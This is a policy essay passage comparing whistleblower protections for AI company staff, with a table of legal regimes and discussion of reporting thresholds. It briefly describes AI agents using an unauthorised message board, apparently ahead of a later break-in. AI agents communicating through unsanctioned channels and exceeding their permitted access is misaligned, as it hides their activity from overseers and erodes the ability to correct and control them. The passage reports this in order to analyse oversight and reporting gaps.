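| Protection | Subject of the report | Permitted recipient | Does lawful but alarming model behaviour count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's channel, in the version scored | A breach of the company's safety policy | The responsible officer, or the board if the report is about that officer | Only if it suggests a breach |
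| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law | The government, or people with authority inside the company | Only if the possible harm is very large |
| New York's general law | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |
| Proposed federal act | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | The company or the government | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |

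These protections would have been a poor fit for the OpenAI team that saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026. Nothing had been damaged yet, and the team may not have thought the behaviour dangerous. Under SB 53, a team member would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the message board pointed to a possible catastrophe. The federal standard is lower, but she would still have had to describe a specific danger, and six weeks before the break-in she probably couldn't have named one. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to argue for the federal bill, but the employee in their hypothetical has already recognised the risk.

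Even an employee who clearly qualifies may find the protection hard to use. She may have to show that her employer dismissed her for her report, when the employer gives another reason and holds most of the records. A successful claim may bring compensation, but probably long after the model she was worried about has been released.

Whistleblower laws protect people who believe their employer is doing something dangerous, but most early signs of trouble don't suggest that. Danish law protects air traffic controllers who promptly report listed events, whether or not they think anyone was in danger. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its new list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Engineers don't have to prove a danger to report these behaviours, but their protection depends on their employer.
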